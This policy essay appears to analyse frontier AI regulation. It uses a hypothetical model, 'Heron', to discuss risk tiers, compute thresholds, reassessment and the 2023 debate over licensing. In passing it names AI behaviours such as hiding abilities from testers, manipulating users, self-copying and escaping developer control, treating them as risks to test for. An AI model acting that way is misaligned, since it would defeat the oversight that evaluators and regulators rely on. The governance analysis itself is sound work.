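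An ability counts as dangerous only if it makes harm significantly more likely than it would be without the model. If Heron can repeat instructions that anyone can find in a library, the testers should compare the risk of harm with Heron to the risk with the library alone. The company also has to consider defences. A model that can find flaws in software is less dangerous if the software's owners can use it to repair those flaws before attackers exploit them.

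Controllability is how reliably Heron does what its developer or user intends. Testers check whether it invents facts, produces abusive text without being asked, refuses harmful requests, and keeps refusing when someone tries to trick it. They should also look for harder cases, such as a model that can hide its abilities from them.

Anderljung and colleagues also suggested examining the model's internal workings. Suppose researchers find that Heron represents what a user believes, and that this representation influences what Heron tells the user is true. They would have evidence that Heron can manipulate people, even if no tester had seen it do so. This could help find unexpected abilities because the researchers would not need to think of the right prompt first. But the methods were immature, and Anderljung and colleagues described assessing controllability as an open area of research.

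Outside experts then examine Heron. Nearly all the specialists surveyed by Schuett and colleagues that spring had supported this practice. The outside experts need skill in drawing out a model's abilities, enough time and money, and access to the features that users will get. If Heron's users will have a search engine, testing the model without one means testing a weaker system. Anderljung and colleagues warned that a shallow audit could create false confidence. They wanted auditors to publish their results or send them to a regulator, taking care with secrets and dangerous details, and to be able to examine later updates quickly.

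### The four risk levels

The results place Heron at one of four levels, and its level determines how the company may release it. Anderljung and colleagues gave a biology example for each level.

| Assessed risk | Example of a model | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school questions about biology and some high-school ones | Releases it without extra restrictions from frontier AI rules |
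| No severe risk discovered, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that reads and combines scientific literature as well as a person, but can't generate new insights | Releases it with careful monitoring and limits on giving the weights to high-risk parties |
| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but, without strong safeguards, could also predict which pathogens would escape a vaccine's protection | Checks who its customers are, restricts fine-tuning, prohibits dangerous uses and monitors strictly |
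| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably prevent | An assistant that can design a pathogen capable of a COVID-scale pandemic and order its manufacture by itself | Does not release it, protects it from theft and considers deleting it |

Suppose Heron summarises biology papers as well as a trained scientist, but nobody has managed to get an original idea out of it. That puts it at the second level, which Anderljung and colleagues designed for models with inconclusive test results. They wrote that such uncertainty can come from new ways of fine-tuning a model or building it into a larger program. A model trained on the literature might produce new ideas once someone connects it to the right software.

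Heron could hardly start at the lowest level, which requires a severe risk to be extremely unlikely even if people enhance the model substantially after release. The school chatbot meets this standard because it is so far from being dangerous. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP is probably much closer to being dangerous, and nobody fully knows its abilities, so most new frontier models would start at the second level at best, however well they did in testing.

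The lowest level brings no extra restrictions, so the company has a financial reason to claim more certainty than it has. This makes outside testers especially useful for judging how much remains unknown. Anderljung and colleagues did not specify how much uncertainty counts as "notable", so two honest teams could choose different levels from the same results.

### Heron's first year on the market

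The company releases Heron through an API in January 2025. Under the three-month schedule, it repeats the lighter risk assessment in April, July, October and the following January, and before any large update. Between these dates it collects incident reports, watches what customers build with the API, and follows research on new ways to enhance models.

Suppose that in May a researcher publishes a program that helps language models plan long series of laboratory experiments. The company tries the program with Heron in July and discovers that the combination can help design vaccines, but can also predict which variants of a virus would escape them. Heron moves to the third level. The company starts checking customers' identities, stops them from fine-tuning the model on biological data, and allows the new program only for approved vaccine research. If these safeguards proved unreliable, Heron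 would move to the fourth level and the company would have to withdraw it.

Anyone who read the researcher's article in May had about two months to try the program before the July assessment. If new techniques appear at random times, the average wait until the next quarterly check is six weeks. More frequent checks would shorten the wait but cost more. Monitoring between checks matters at least as much as how often they happen, because a company that reads the article in May can run the test that week.

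Now suppose that nobody publishes such a program, and no clear evidence of severe risk from Heron has emerged by January 2026. The suggested 12 months would be over, and Heron could move to the lowest level. Requiring only that no such evidence has emerged is a weaker standard than the one at release, when a model can enter the lowest level only if it is very unlikely to pose a severe risk even after substantial enhancement.

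The two standards would be closer if the company had to show in January 2026 that capable people had searched for dangerous uses. Anderljung and colleagues did not require this, but they did recommend the quarterly checks for deployed models generally. Heron's move to the lowest level therefore need not end the checks, and a later discovery could move the model up again.

### Less training, more ability

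The compute threshold was based on the assumption that the most capable models would be those trained with the most compute. In 2025 that was no longer reliably true. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as programming.

Developers train a model in two phases. In pre-training, the long first phase, the model learns to predict text, and post-training is everything after it. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found new ways to use post-training to teach models to reason before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimated that these methods let a developer use a tenth of the pre-training compute without losing performance. In its example,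 a developer could match a model that took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

If Heron's developer had used these methods, it could have matched the planned model with roughly 10^25 FLOP. That reduction is about the same as from two years of threefold progress, and would have left Heron well below the threshold. These estimates cover only the final training run. Developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5.

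Epoch AI expected the fall to be temporary, because post-training would soon use enough compute to push the totals up again, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more than GPT-4.5. By late 2026 the totals appear to have risen. On 30 November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. His figure is an advocate's estimate, since he was arguing against a proposed 10^25 cutoff that he thought would burden smaller developers. If it is about right, a threshold of 10^26 still covers the largest models, but smaller models that fall below it can come close to them in capability.

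Compute used to run the model is harder to fit into the scheme. Reasoning models usually give better answers when they have more of it. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gave a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in this compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pre-training compute. By this rule, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP that gets 100 times the usual compute for an answer performs like one trained with about 2.5 × 10^26. Its user then has a system that performs like one above the threshold, although the model itself remains below it.

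Ord noted that the gains are largest for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and that many techniques stop helping after a certain point, although developers were quickly finding ways to use more compute. A result from Heron's testers therefore applies only to the amount of compute they allowed. If they spend $10 on each problem and find nothing, they have learned little about what a state could do with $10,000. A higher budget is in effect another enhancement after release, and it requires no new technique.

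As a possible fix, Ord suggested covering all models above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, plus models above a lower figure, perhaps 10^24, if post-training enables them to benefit from large amounts of compute during use. The regulator would then have to decide which models benefit enough, so the rule would lose some of the clarity that made a threshold attractive. Counting the compute used when a model runs would be even harder, because the same model would be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

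Laws adopted since 2023 still rely on training compute, with thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 FLOP in California and New York (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). *Beyond Training* (2026) found no existing threshold rule that imposes duties based on the compute used to run a model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites pre-training compute as an example of a proxy that can go wrong. It instead defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. This definition would cover an efficient small model, but only after someone had trained and tested it, so the company planning Heron would again not know in advance whether the rules applied.

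### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed avoiding the problem by regulating companies. Their sample legislation would apply to any developer that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. They called the figure illustrative and suggested lawmakers could use spending on compute instead. They thought five to ten American firms produced frontier systems, and expected this group to change more slowly than the models.

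Company-based rules suit unexpected abilities partly because the regulator does not have to guess which model will have them. If Heron's developer meets the spending test, the rules apply to Heron, to a small model that reasons unusually well, and to a group of small models working together. They can also cover risks not tied to any single model, such as a stolen algorithm, a disloyal employee, or the use of an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. Ball and Ramakrishnan compared this to banking, where a failure in a bank's procedures can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight.

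The spending test also has gaps. Heron costs about $100 million in compute at the white paper's prices. If its developer spends $400 million a year on all research and development, the developer falls outside a $1 billion rule even though Heron exceeds 10^26 FLOP. Progress in algorithms would widen this gap because it keeps lowering the cost of matching a given model. A group that downloads an open model and adds a dangerous ability might spend almost nothing. But a large company could be subject to the rules without building a model near the frontier.

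Lawmakers could combine the two tests, covering any developer that exceeds either the spending or the compute figure. Ball and Ramakrishnan were open to mixed designs, including one in which a single large model brings the whole company under the rules.

A regulator that applies its rules to companies would still have to decide which of their models to test thoroughly. Heron's developer might release twenty versions in a year, and outside experts cannot spend months on each. The regulator could rank them partly by training compute, along with quick test results and the amount of compute customers may use for each answer. A mistake in that ranking would matter less than a mistake about whether the rules apply at all, because the company would still have to secure the model, report incidents and repeat its assessments.

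## July to November 2023: how other proposals made the case

In the months around the white paper's release, several other groups advised governments on how to oversee advanced AI. Most agreed with Anderljung and colleagues that developers cannot foresee everything a model will be able to do. However, some wanted a register or compulsory tests and did not ask for a licence, and those that did want licences mostly defended them on other grounds.

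### The October statement by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues

On 24 October 2023, a week before an international summit on AI safety in Britain, 24 researchers published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a short joint statement warning of large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control over AI. They included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who are among the best-known researchers in the field, as well as the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and several experts based in China.

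One co-author wrote in an online discussion that industry had taken no part. This is broadly right, but the acknowledgements in the 2024 version list an adviser to Google DeepMind and several people who had founded or led companies.

Bengio and colleagues mentioned unforeseen abilities in their first paragraph. They recalled that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, could not reliably count to ten, and wrote that new abilities and behaviours emerge as developers scale up their systems, without anyone programming them. Later they added that developers discover some abilities only during training or well after deployment. They concluded directly from this that research should produce better tests to find hazardous abilities earlier. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

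Bengio and colleagues worried most about autonomous AI, meaning systems that can plan, act in the world and pursue goals. Such a system might pursue an aim that its developer never intended, and people might be unable to stop it. This is an extreme form of the deployment safety problem. They addressed proliferation, in the white paper's sense, mainly by demanding that companies protect the most capable systems even from state hackers. They did not discuss whether developers should release their models openly.

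Bengio and colleagues asked regulators to require model registration, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and to monitor model development and the use of supercomputers. They argued that governments cannot regulate effectively without knowing what developers are doing. Their October text does not specify what a developer would have to enter in the register. They wanted to spare small, predictable models needless bureaucracy and to concentrate on the few most powerful systems, which they expected to have the "most hazardous and unpredictable capabilities". They also wanted regulators to test advanced systems before deployment for abilities such as copying themselves or making pandemic pathogens widely accessible.

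The passage on licences covers far fewer models and would not have required a licence for those of 2023. Bengio and colleagues wrote that governments "must be prepared to license" the development of "exceptionally capable future AI systems", such as models that could circumvent human control. They added that governments should be ready to pause such development if worrying abilities appeared. These powers would apply until adequate protections existed.

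Bengio and colleagues asked for a licence to develop, which Anderljung and colleagues had treated as the more tentative option. They were concerned that a system could escape its developer's control during training or internal testing, so a permit at release could come too late. Like the white paper's main argument for a deployment licence, this argument depends on how severe the harm would be, not on whether the capabilities are unexpected.

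A policy supplement accompanied the statement. It defined frontier AI models almost exactly as the white paper did, according to the Canadian news report *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations* in BetaKit. BetaKit lists licensing and a registry side by side among the recommendations, along with powers to audit developers and pause their work. The main statement gives the two very different scopes, treating registration as an ordinary duty and licensing as a power held in reserve.

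### What changed in the 2024 version

The journal Science published a longer version on 20 May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. This version moves the remark about unforeseen abilities from the opening to the start of a detailed argument about testing. In that argument, Bengio and colleagues call for methods to draw out a model's abilities and to predict them before training. Like the white paper, the new version warns that tests cannot reliably rule out a dangerous ability.

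For this reason they wanted large safety margins wherever a decision depends on a model not having a certain ability. For example, a rule might forbid the release of any model that can complete half the steps of a particular cyberattack. If better prompts and tools could triple a model's score after release, regulators would have to set the limit at about 17% in testing. A model that scored 20% would fail, since it might reach 60% in use. If testers drew out enough of a model's abilities that later improvements could raise its score by only half, regulators could raise the limit to about 33%. Better tests would allow regulators to approve more models at the same level of risk.

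The duty to register also became more specific. A revised text of the 2023 statement had already changed "model registration" to the registration of frontier systems in development, so that officials would know about a model before its release. In the 2024 version, developers would register key information about their frontier systems and their training data, and keep it current for each system's lifetime. Outside auditors could examine a model's inner workings and fine-tune it from the start of development. Bengio and colleagues criticised recent policies that only required companies to report the results of voluntary or vaguely specified tests shortly before deployment.

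Like Anderljung and Korinek in January, they also wanted developers to carry the burden of proof by making safety cases, partly because governments might not acquire the necessary expertise quickly. They thought people who disagree about the future of AI could accept this rule, because a developer can more easily show that a system is safe if its abilities are limited. If AI progressed slowly, the rule would be a small burden.

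Both versions would hold developers liable for harms that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, which seems to excuse them when an ability takes them by surprise. The 2024 version also adds that these include harms that "foreseeably arise from deploying powerful AI systems whose behavior they cannot predict". A developer can foresee that a system it does not understand might do serious damage, even if it does not foresee a particular attack. Similarly, the law can hold a tiger's keeper liable even if the keeper did not know whom the tiger would bite.

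The passage on licences hardly changed. It still concerns the development of exceptionally capable future systems, such as autonomous systems that could escape human control. In the later version, Bengio and colleagues wrote much more about unforeseen abilities and used them to justify stricter testing, wider access for auditors and a heavier burden of proof, but they did not extend licensing to more models.

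They suggested that governments adopt policies whose strict requirements take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. This avoids having to agree in advance on when dangerous systems will arrive. But a development licence has to come before training, when nobody can yet test the model, so the milestone would have to be one that an earlier model had reached.

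A rule might require developers to get a licence before training the successor to any model that passes at least half of a set of tests for copying itself to other computers. If successive models pass 20%, 55% and 80% of the tests, the developer needs a licence for the third. If the second model passes 90% instead, the developer has already built a highly capable self-copying system without a licence. Milestones like this therefore offer least protection against sudden jumps in ability, which are part of the unexpected capabilities problem. A compute threshold can cover the second model before training, but it also covers many harmless models.

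### Advice to the White House

In May 2023, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for advice on national priorities for AI. One question was whether the government could learn from oversight through "registration, incentives, certification, or licensing" in other industries. The 2023 proposals include similar tools partly because officials had already asked about them.

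Four researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) replied on 7 July, a day after the white paper appeared. In *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2023), they wrote that new abilities can emerge "unintentionally and unpredictably" as developers scale up their models, some of them possibly dangerous. They linked this to specific duties more clearly than the white paper had. They argued that developers should have to assess risks before deployment, to reduce the chance of releasing a model with unknown dangerous abilities. Developers should also keep monitoring the model, because new information and new ways of enhancing it can change the assessed risk. If something significant came to light, they would have to repeat the assessment and update their safeguards.

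The GovAI researchers also wanted developers to report training runs above a compute threshold. As a first step, they proposed a voluntary pilot in which companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would tell the government about their compute use and test results before and during training. Shortly before release, a developer could also give a government body direct access to the model.

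Schuett and colleagues were unsure whether the next generation of frontier models would need a licence. They thought the other duties they had proposed might be enough and warned that licences could stifle innovation, although they urged policymakers to consider licensing seriously. They stopped short of recommending licences even though Anderljung, a co-author, personally favoured them. Their position shows that someone can fully accept the unexpected capabilities problem without calling for licensing.

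Two weeks later, three researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, went further. In *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence” Request for Information*, Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) gave the white paper's three problems as reasons for special rules on frontier models.

Because abilities are hard to predict, Fist and colleagues concluded that training compute should determine which models the rules cover, as in the white paper's simplest option, and that assessments of the individual model should then determine how to treat it. They suggested a threshold of 10^27 bit operations, a measure that counts an operation on 16-bit numbers as 16. For a model trained with 16-bit numbers, this is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a little below the white paper's example of 10^26. They thought the threshold would cover only a handful of developers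 able to spend around $100 million on a model.

Fist and colleagues also wanted developers to revisit their assessments after release, much as drug regulators watch for side effects once a medicine is on sale. Significant further training or better benchmark scores could also trigger a new assessment. They preferred that developers offer access through an API rather than release models for download. The government could encourage these practices without a new law by making them a condition of its own contracts.

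Fist and colleagues asked for a federal licence to deploy frontier models, and ideally another to develop them. They justified the deployment licence by the risks future systems could pose and the difficulty of controlling a model once people can download it. They justified the development licence by the risk of theft and leaks and the blurred line between development and deployment. They did not mention unpredictable abilities in either argument, although these had appeared prominently in their introduction.

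They expected the licensing threshold to rise slowly as AI and safety measures improved, so that it would not burden smaller companies. But elsewhere in their response they noted that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to build a dangerous model, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

### Proposals built around a single tool

Other groups each concentrated on one measure. In July 2023 the legal scholars Gillian Hadfield and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly wrote *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They wanted governments to know what large models companies were building. Their case for a registry would hold even if every model's capabilities were forecast correctly, because officials cannot inspect a model or trace its owner without knowing that it exists.

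A register relies on developers to come forward. In October, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a check on them in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to verify who their customers are and report suspicious ones, as banks have to. They thought this could warn the government of sudden advances in AI, and it would let a provider cut off a dangerous project. Schuett and colleagues, including Heim, had made a similar recommendation in July. The warning would be indirect, since a provider can see how much compute a customer uses but not necessarily what the resulting model can do. A developer with its own data centre would need a separate duty to report.

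Elizabeth Seger, who also co-wrote the GovAI response, led a September paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. She and her co-authors argued that some models of the near future might be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, and looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness. Their main concern was proliferation, but unexpected abilities strengthen the argument for delay, since an open release cannot be undone.

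National rules don't cover developers in other countries. In August, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed an international body that would certify countries instead of companies. A country would be certified if its rules and enforcement met international standards, and other countries could refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries. This would address proliferation by reproduction, in which a developer abroad builds an equally capable model under weaker rules. The scheme would enforce whatever standards governments agreed on, so it could work with or without national licences.

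*AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023) made the most direct request for licensing on 25 October, the day after the statement by Bengio and colleagues. In this open letter to congressional leaders, the campaign groups Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute asked for a federal licensing system run by a body like the US road safety regulator. A developer would have to show that an advanced system was ethical, fair, safe and reliable, and that its benefits outweighed its risks. The two groups wanted flexible rules both before and after deployment because, they said, AI was a moving target. But much of what the licence would check was a known problem, since unfair or unreliable systems already existed in 2023.

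### The same premise, different tools

| Proposal | Main problem or concern | What it would introduce | How the two are connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, July | All three problems | Standards, reporting and possibly licences | Mostly as a package |
| GovAI response, July | All three problems | Risk assessments, monitoring and reports of training runs, with licences left open | Unexpected abilities justify assessment and monitoring |
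| Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, July | Governments' lack of information | A national registry | Officials cannot oversee models they do not know about |
| CNAS response, July | All three problems | Repeated assessments and a licence to deploy, ideally also one to develop | Unexpected abilities justify assessments; future risks and proliferation justify licences |
| Trager and colleagues, August | Weak rules in other countries, a route to proliferation | International certification of countries | Trade restrictions give countries a reason to comply |
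| Seger and colleagues, September | Proliferation through open release | Restraint in releasing the most capable models | Nobody can recall a published model |
| Egan and Heim, October | Sudden advances and proliferation | Customer checks by compute providers | Heavy use of compute gives an early warning |
| Bengio and colleagues, October | Unexpected abilities and loss of control | Registration and tests, with development licences for exceptional future systems | Unexpected abilities justify tests; loss of control justifies licences |
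| Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, October | Present harms and emerging threats | A licence to deploy | Developers must show that benefits outweigh risks |

Some proposals treated registration or reporting separately from licensing. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed a registry as a measure in its own right, the GovAI researchers wanted reports but were undecided on licensing, and Bengio and colleagues would have registered many models that needed no licence. The CNAS researchers, Bengio and colleagues and the two campaign groups each gave reasons for licensing other than unexpected abilities, such as severe harm, the spread of models or harms that people could already see. When the proposals did connect unexpected abilities to a specific duty, it was usually a duty to test, to monitor or to inform the government.

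The proposals had many authors in common. Anderljung and Schuett worked on the white paper, the GovAI response and the paper on open release. Fist, the lead author of the CNAS response, also co-wrote the white paper, as did Trager and Hadfield. Heim did not co-write the white paper, but he contributed to the GovAI response and the paper on certifying countries. Similar wording in these documents is therefore weak evidence that groups reached the same view independently.

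Shared authorship explains less about the October statement, since Hadfield was the only one of its 24 authors who had also co-written the white paper. Bengio, however, had co-written the May paper by Shevlane and colleagues on testing for extreme risks. In the statement, Bengio and colleagues cite the white paper and the 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues for their phrase about hazardous and unpredictable capabilities. For registration, they cite the white paper and the registry proposal, among other works.

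The GovAI response, the CNAS response and the October statement all cite the 2022 paper on emergent abilities by Wei and colleagues. If that paper misread its evidence, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued, all three would lose some of their support. Only Fist and colleagues mentioned this challenge, in a footnote that also cites Wei's reply. The dispute matters less to their case for repeated assessments than to their case for acting before abilities appear, because users can discover new uses for a finished model even if its scores rose smoothly during development.

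## The dispute over licensing

Critics of licensing could argue that AI models don't have unexpected abilities, that such abilities don't call for a licence, or that licensing would do harm. Schaeffer and colleagues had given reasons to doubt that abilities emerge suddenly, but the main critics made little use of them. Most accepted that nobody knows everything a general-purpose model can do, and some argued that this made a licence less useful.

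### Concentrated power and captured regulators

Jeremy Howard (2023), a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing could hand control of AI to a few companies and officials. He published it on 10 July, four days after the white paper. Anderljung and Jade Leung, who co-wrote the white paper, had given him advance copies of it, and Yonadav Shavit, another co-author, helped him strengthen his criticism.

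Howard's premise was that nobody can make a general-purpose tool, such as a pen, a computer or an AI model, incapable of harm. If a regulator insists on safety, the developer has to keep the model to itself and offer the public a restricted service. In 2023, for instance, OpenAI's customers could query GPT-4 but could not examine its parameters, while people inside the company could retrain the full model, study it and use it to build better ones.

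He thought society could live with such rules if progress in AI levelled off. But if AI became the most powerful technology in history, the groups with full access could become more powerful than any state. Everyone else would have good reason to steal a model, train their own, or seek a senior position in a company or agency that controlled one. A development licence would add to the problem, because a new company would need permission to build a model as good as the existing ones. The licensing board might be the most powerful group in the world, so companies would have every reason to capture it, that is, to make it serve their interests instead of the public's.

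Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had similar concerns. Howard lists five risks that they expected if licensing left only a handful of companies able to build the best models. With so few models in use, a security flaw could affect many products at once, and the same mistakes could recur everywhere. If a model wrongly rejected a job applicant at one company, for example, it would do the same at every other company that used it. The companies building the models would also decide what counts as acceptable speech, could influence people's opinions, and could capture their regulator.

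In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) cite evidence from other licensed industries, including an estimate that bringing a new medicine to the American market cost a median of $1.141 billion, and research that links lobbying by physicians' groups to occupational licensing in health care. The estimate covers all research and development, so it does not show how much of the cost comes from the approval process. The lobbying research is more direct evidence that licence holders may want others to need licences.

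Howard wrote that the white paper failed to address the gap between people with full access to a model and everyone else. That is too harsh, because Anderljung and colleagues did warn that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies. They also warned that corrupt or authoritarian governments could abuse the power to block AI development, and that reliance on industry experts could bias the rules. They proposed subsidies to help smaller developers comply, powers to stop companies abusing a dominant position, and public support for wide access to low-risk systems. They suggested guarding against regulatory capture by consulting many interest groups, using independent experts, rotating officials between posts, and making officials wait before taking jobs with companies they have regulated.

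In January 2024 Anderljung and Korinek conceded that extra burdens on the most advanced developers might make the market more concentrated. They wanted governments to use antitrust law and to subsidise smaller players, for example through a National AI Research Resource.

These remedies deal with market power better than with Howard's main concern. A subsidy can help a small company apply for a licence, and antitrust law can stop a large one from shutting out competitors, but neither gives the public the full version of a model whose weights must stay secret. This gap in access already existed without licensing, however. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Howard noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released few if any significant language models for years, so a law against releasing models would not hurt them. Such a law would hurt the developers who are narrowing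 the gap by publishing their weights.

The burden on newcomers depends on how the rules define a frontier model. If compliance costs $5 million, it adds 5% to the cost of a $100 million model. If better algorithms cut the cost of matching that model by two-thirds each year, a competitor could match it after two years for about $11 million, and compliance would add 45%. A fixed compute threshold would exempt the cheaper model. If a regulator lowered the threshold to keep covering a known danger, smaller developers would come under the rules and face a proportionally larger cost.

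The objection about concentration and capture concerns the side effects of licensing, so it does not refute the claim about unexpected abilities. In one respect the claim strengthens the objection, because people with access to the full model are best placed to discover a hidden ability and use it before outsiders know it exists. The objection is strongest against a licence to develop a model or release its weights, and much weaker against a general duty to test and report, which does not let officials choose who may build a model.

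### Whether officials could judge a model

Howard feared an agency that was too powerful. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment*, a November 2023 policy brief based on work by Guha and colleagues, warned instead that a licensing system might be technically or institutionally infeasible. Such a system would need a dedicated agency, clear rules on who must apply, and standards for tests before release, all of which would take months or years to establish.

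Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the full article's 11 authors, had proposed a national registry for large models in July 2023. Guha and colleagues also raise problems with registries, including criteria that do not track risk and developers who evade the rules, but they treat registration as a much lighter task than licensing.

Before deciding on a licence, officials would have to settle which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. They would also need a standard for a product without a fixed purpose. Guha and colleagues compare this with crash tests, which work because they imitate common accidents. But when a company builds a foundation model, nobody can list all the ways people will use it. Developers also update their models often, and an update that fixes one fault may make a model easier to misuse in another way, so the agency would have to decide which updates require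 a new licence.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already licenses some AI. By August 2024 it had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, the first in 1995. Each device has a stated medical purpose, so a reviewer knows what to measure. Updates are difficult even for these devices, and the FDA has begun to explore plans in which a single approval covers certain later changes, though not, for example, a change in the kind of patient. For a general-purpose model, the change that matters may be a new prompt or tool that the company has never heard of and so cannot describe in advance.

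Slow review is another difficulty. Guha and colleagues report that the FDA's median review time for new drugs was 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications had fallen to 10.1 months, but researchers suspected that the agency was relying on weaker evidence. According to the white paper, competitors commonly reproduced a new result within one to two years, so a ten-month review by an AI regulator would use up much of that time.

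Developers abroad might also ignore the rules. Koonin, in a paper published by the Hoover Institution, argues that no single country can control which AI abilities exist, because researchers publish their methods and anyone can buy computing power. He thinks regulating particular uses is feasible, and that people wrongly assume the same is true of controlling development. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested applying the rules to any model that people in a country can use, wherever the developer is based. A foreign company that wants American customers would then have a reason to comply. This would not stop a criminal who downloads a foreign model or a hostile state that builds its own.

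The best reply to the objection that governments lack expertise is that they can acquire it. Anderljung and Korinek proposed a new federal regulator, possibly within the Department of Commerce, that would draw on the recently announced AI Safety Institute. Guha and colleagues recommended trying "regulatory sandboxes," in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, before any licensing system. Officials would learn how to examine models before they had to approve or reject them.

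Weak tests are also a problem for the alternatives to licensing. Stanford HAI acknowledged that many of its concerns also apply to registration, disclosure and auditing. A company that tests its own model and decides whether to release it has no better tests than an official would, but only a licensing requirement delays release when the results are inconclusive. The lack of good tests therefore makes licensing more expensive and unsupervised release more dangerous.

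Guha and colleagues thus challenge the argument that unexpected abilities justify licensing. They make a good case against introducing a full licensing system in 2023, when the necessary tests and staff did not exist. Their case is weaker as a permanent objection, because a government could develop the tests and hire the staff.

### What drug approval takes for granted

Marcus had asked the Senate for a review like the FDA's, and Anderljung and colleagues had compared a deployment licence to the approval of medicines. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined what makes that approval work. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test a product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed.

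If a regulator can veto a product based on its tests, the company runs more tests than it otherwise would, because the regulator is harder to convince than its own managers. The company also has reason to be honest, since it will soon need approval for its next product. This is one of the better arguments for a licence over a simple duty to test, though Anderljung and colleagues did not make it.

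But the system depends on conditions that frontier AI does not yet meet:

| What approval needs | New medicines | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A defined product | A particular molecule | A model that developers update and others fine-tune or build into larger programs |
| A defined harm | Mostly known side effects, such as liver damage, with established ways to measure them | Many possible harms, including some that nobody has imagined |
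| Reliable trials | Results from large numbers of comparable patients | Mainly attempts to provoke bad behaviour, in scenarios that the testers think of |
| Visible development | Companies need the FDA's clearance to study a drug | Large training runs may be visible from their use of compute, but later changes often are not |

Unknown abilities make the product hard to define because small changes to a model can reveal or create them. If a customer fine-tunes a licensed model, the regulator has to decide whether the result is a new product and whether evidence about the old version still applies. Doctors can combine reports from thousands of patients because all of them took the same molecule, but two incidents with nominally the same AI model may involve different tools, instructions and safeguards.

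The harm is hard to define because the regulator does not know what to look for. Carpenter and Ezell draw on the economist Frank Knight, who described situations in which people can list the possible events but not say how likely each one is. They think the problem may be worse for AI, because people may be unable even to complete the list. For example, they could leave out an ability that no tester has thought of.

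The statistics behind drug trials do not carry over to the misuse of AI models, because an attacker does not choose prompts at random. If a drug causes a serious side effect in one patient in 1,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999^3000) of producing at least one case. If 3,000 ordinary users talk to a model without incident, the regulator has no similar assurance about misuse.

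Expert testers can try to think like attackers, but they are limited by what they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this testing to the stress tests that financial regulators use to see whether an institution could survive a crisis. Regulators ran such tests before the 2008 crash, but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Refusing approval also achieves less than it does with medicines, because somebody could steal a rejected model and use it immediately, whereas a failed drug usually goes unused and few people would want to steal it. A deployment licence would therefore need strong security rules that applied before the regulator decided.

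For models whose risk assessment left notable uncertainty, the white paper suggested particularly careful monitoring and limits on passing the weights to high-risk parties. Experience with medicines suggests that companies may not do the checks they promise. A study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008 found that, five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research. An AI regulator could suspend the licence of a company that failed to do its promised checks, but it would have to notice the failure and be willing to take a popular product off the market.

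Carpenter and Ezell left open the possibility of requiring approval for frontier AI, noting that American drug regulation took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law let the government remove medicines from sale but did not require approval in advance. The government began requiring review before sale in the 1930s and proof that a drug works in 1962. Advances in pharmacology and statistics over the same period made the stricter rules practicable. Reporting requirements for AI could similarly produce the evidence that a later licensing system would need. The small number of frontier developers and their conspicuous use of computing power would make oversight easier.

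If the government regulated companies, as Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025, a regulator would no longer have to decide when an altered model becomes a new product, because the same company would be responsible for both versions. The regulator would still need a definition of harm and a reliable test.

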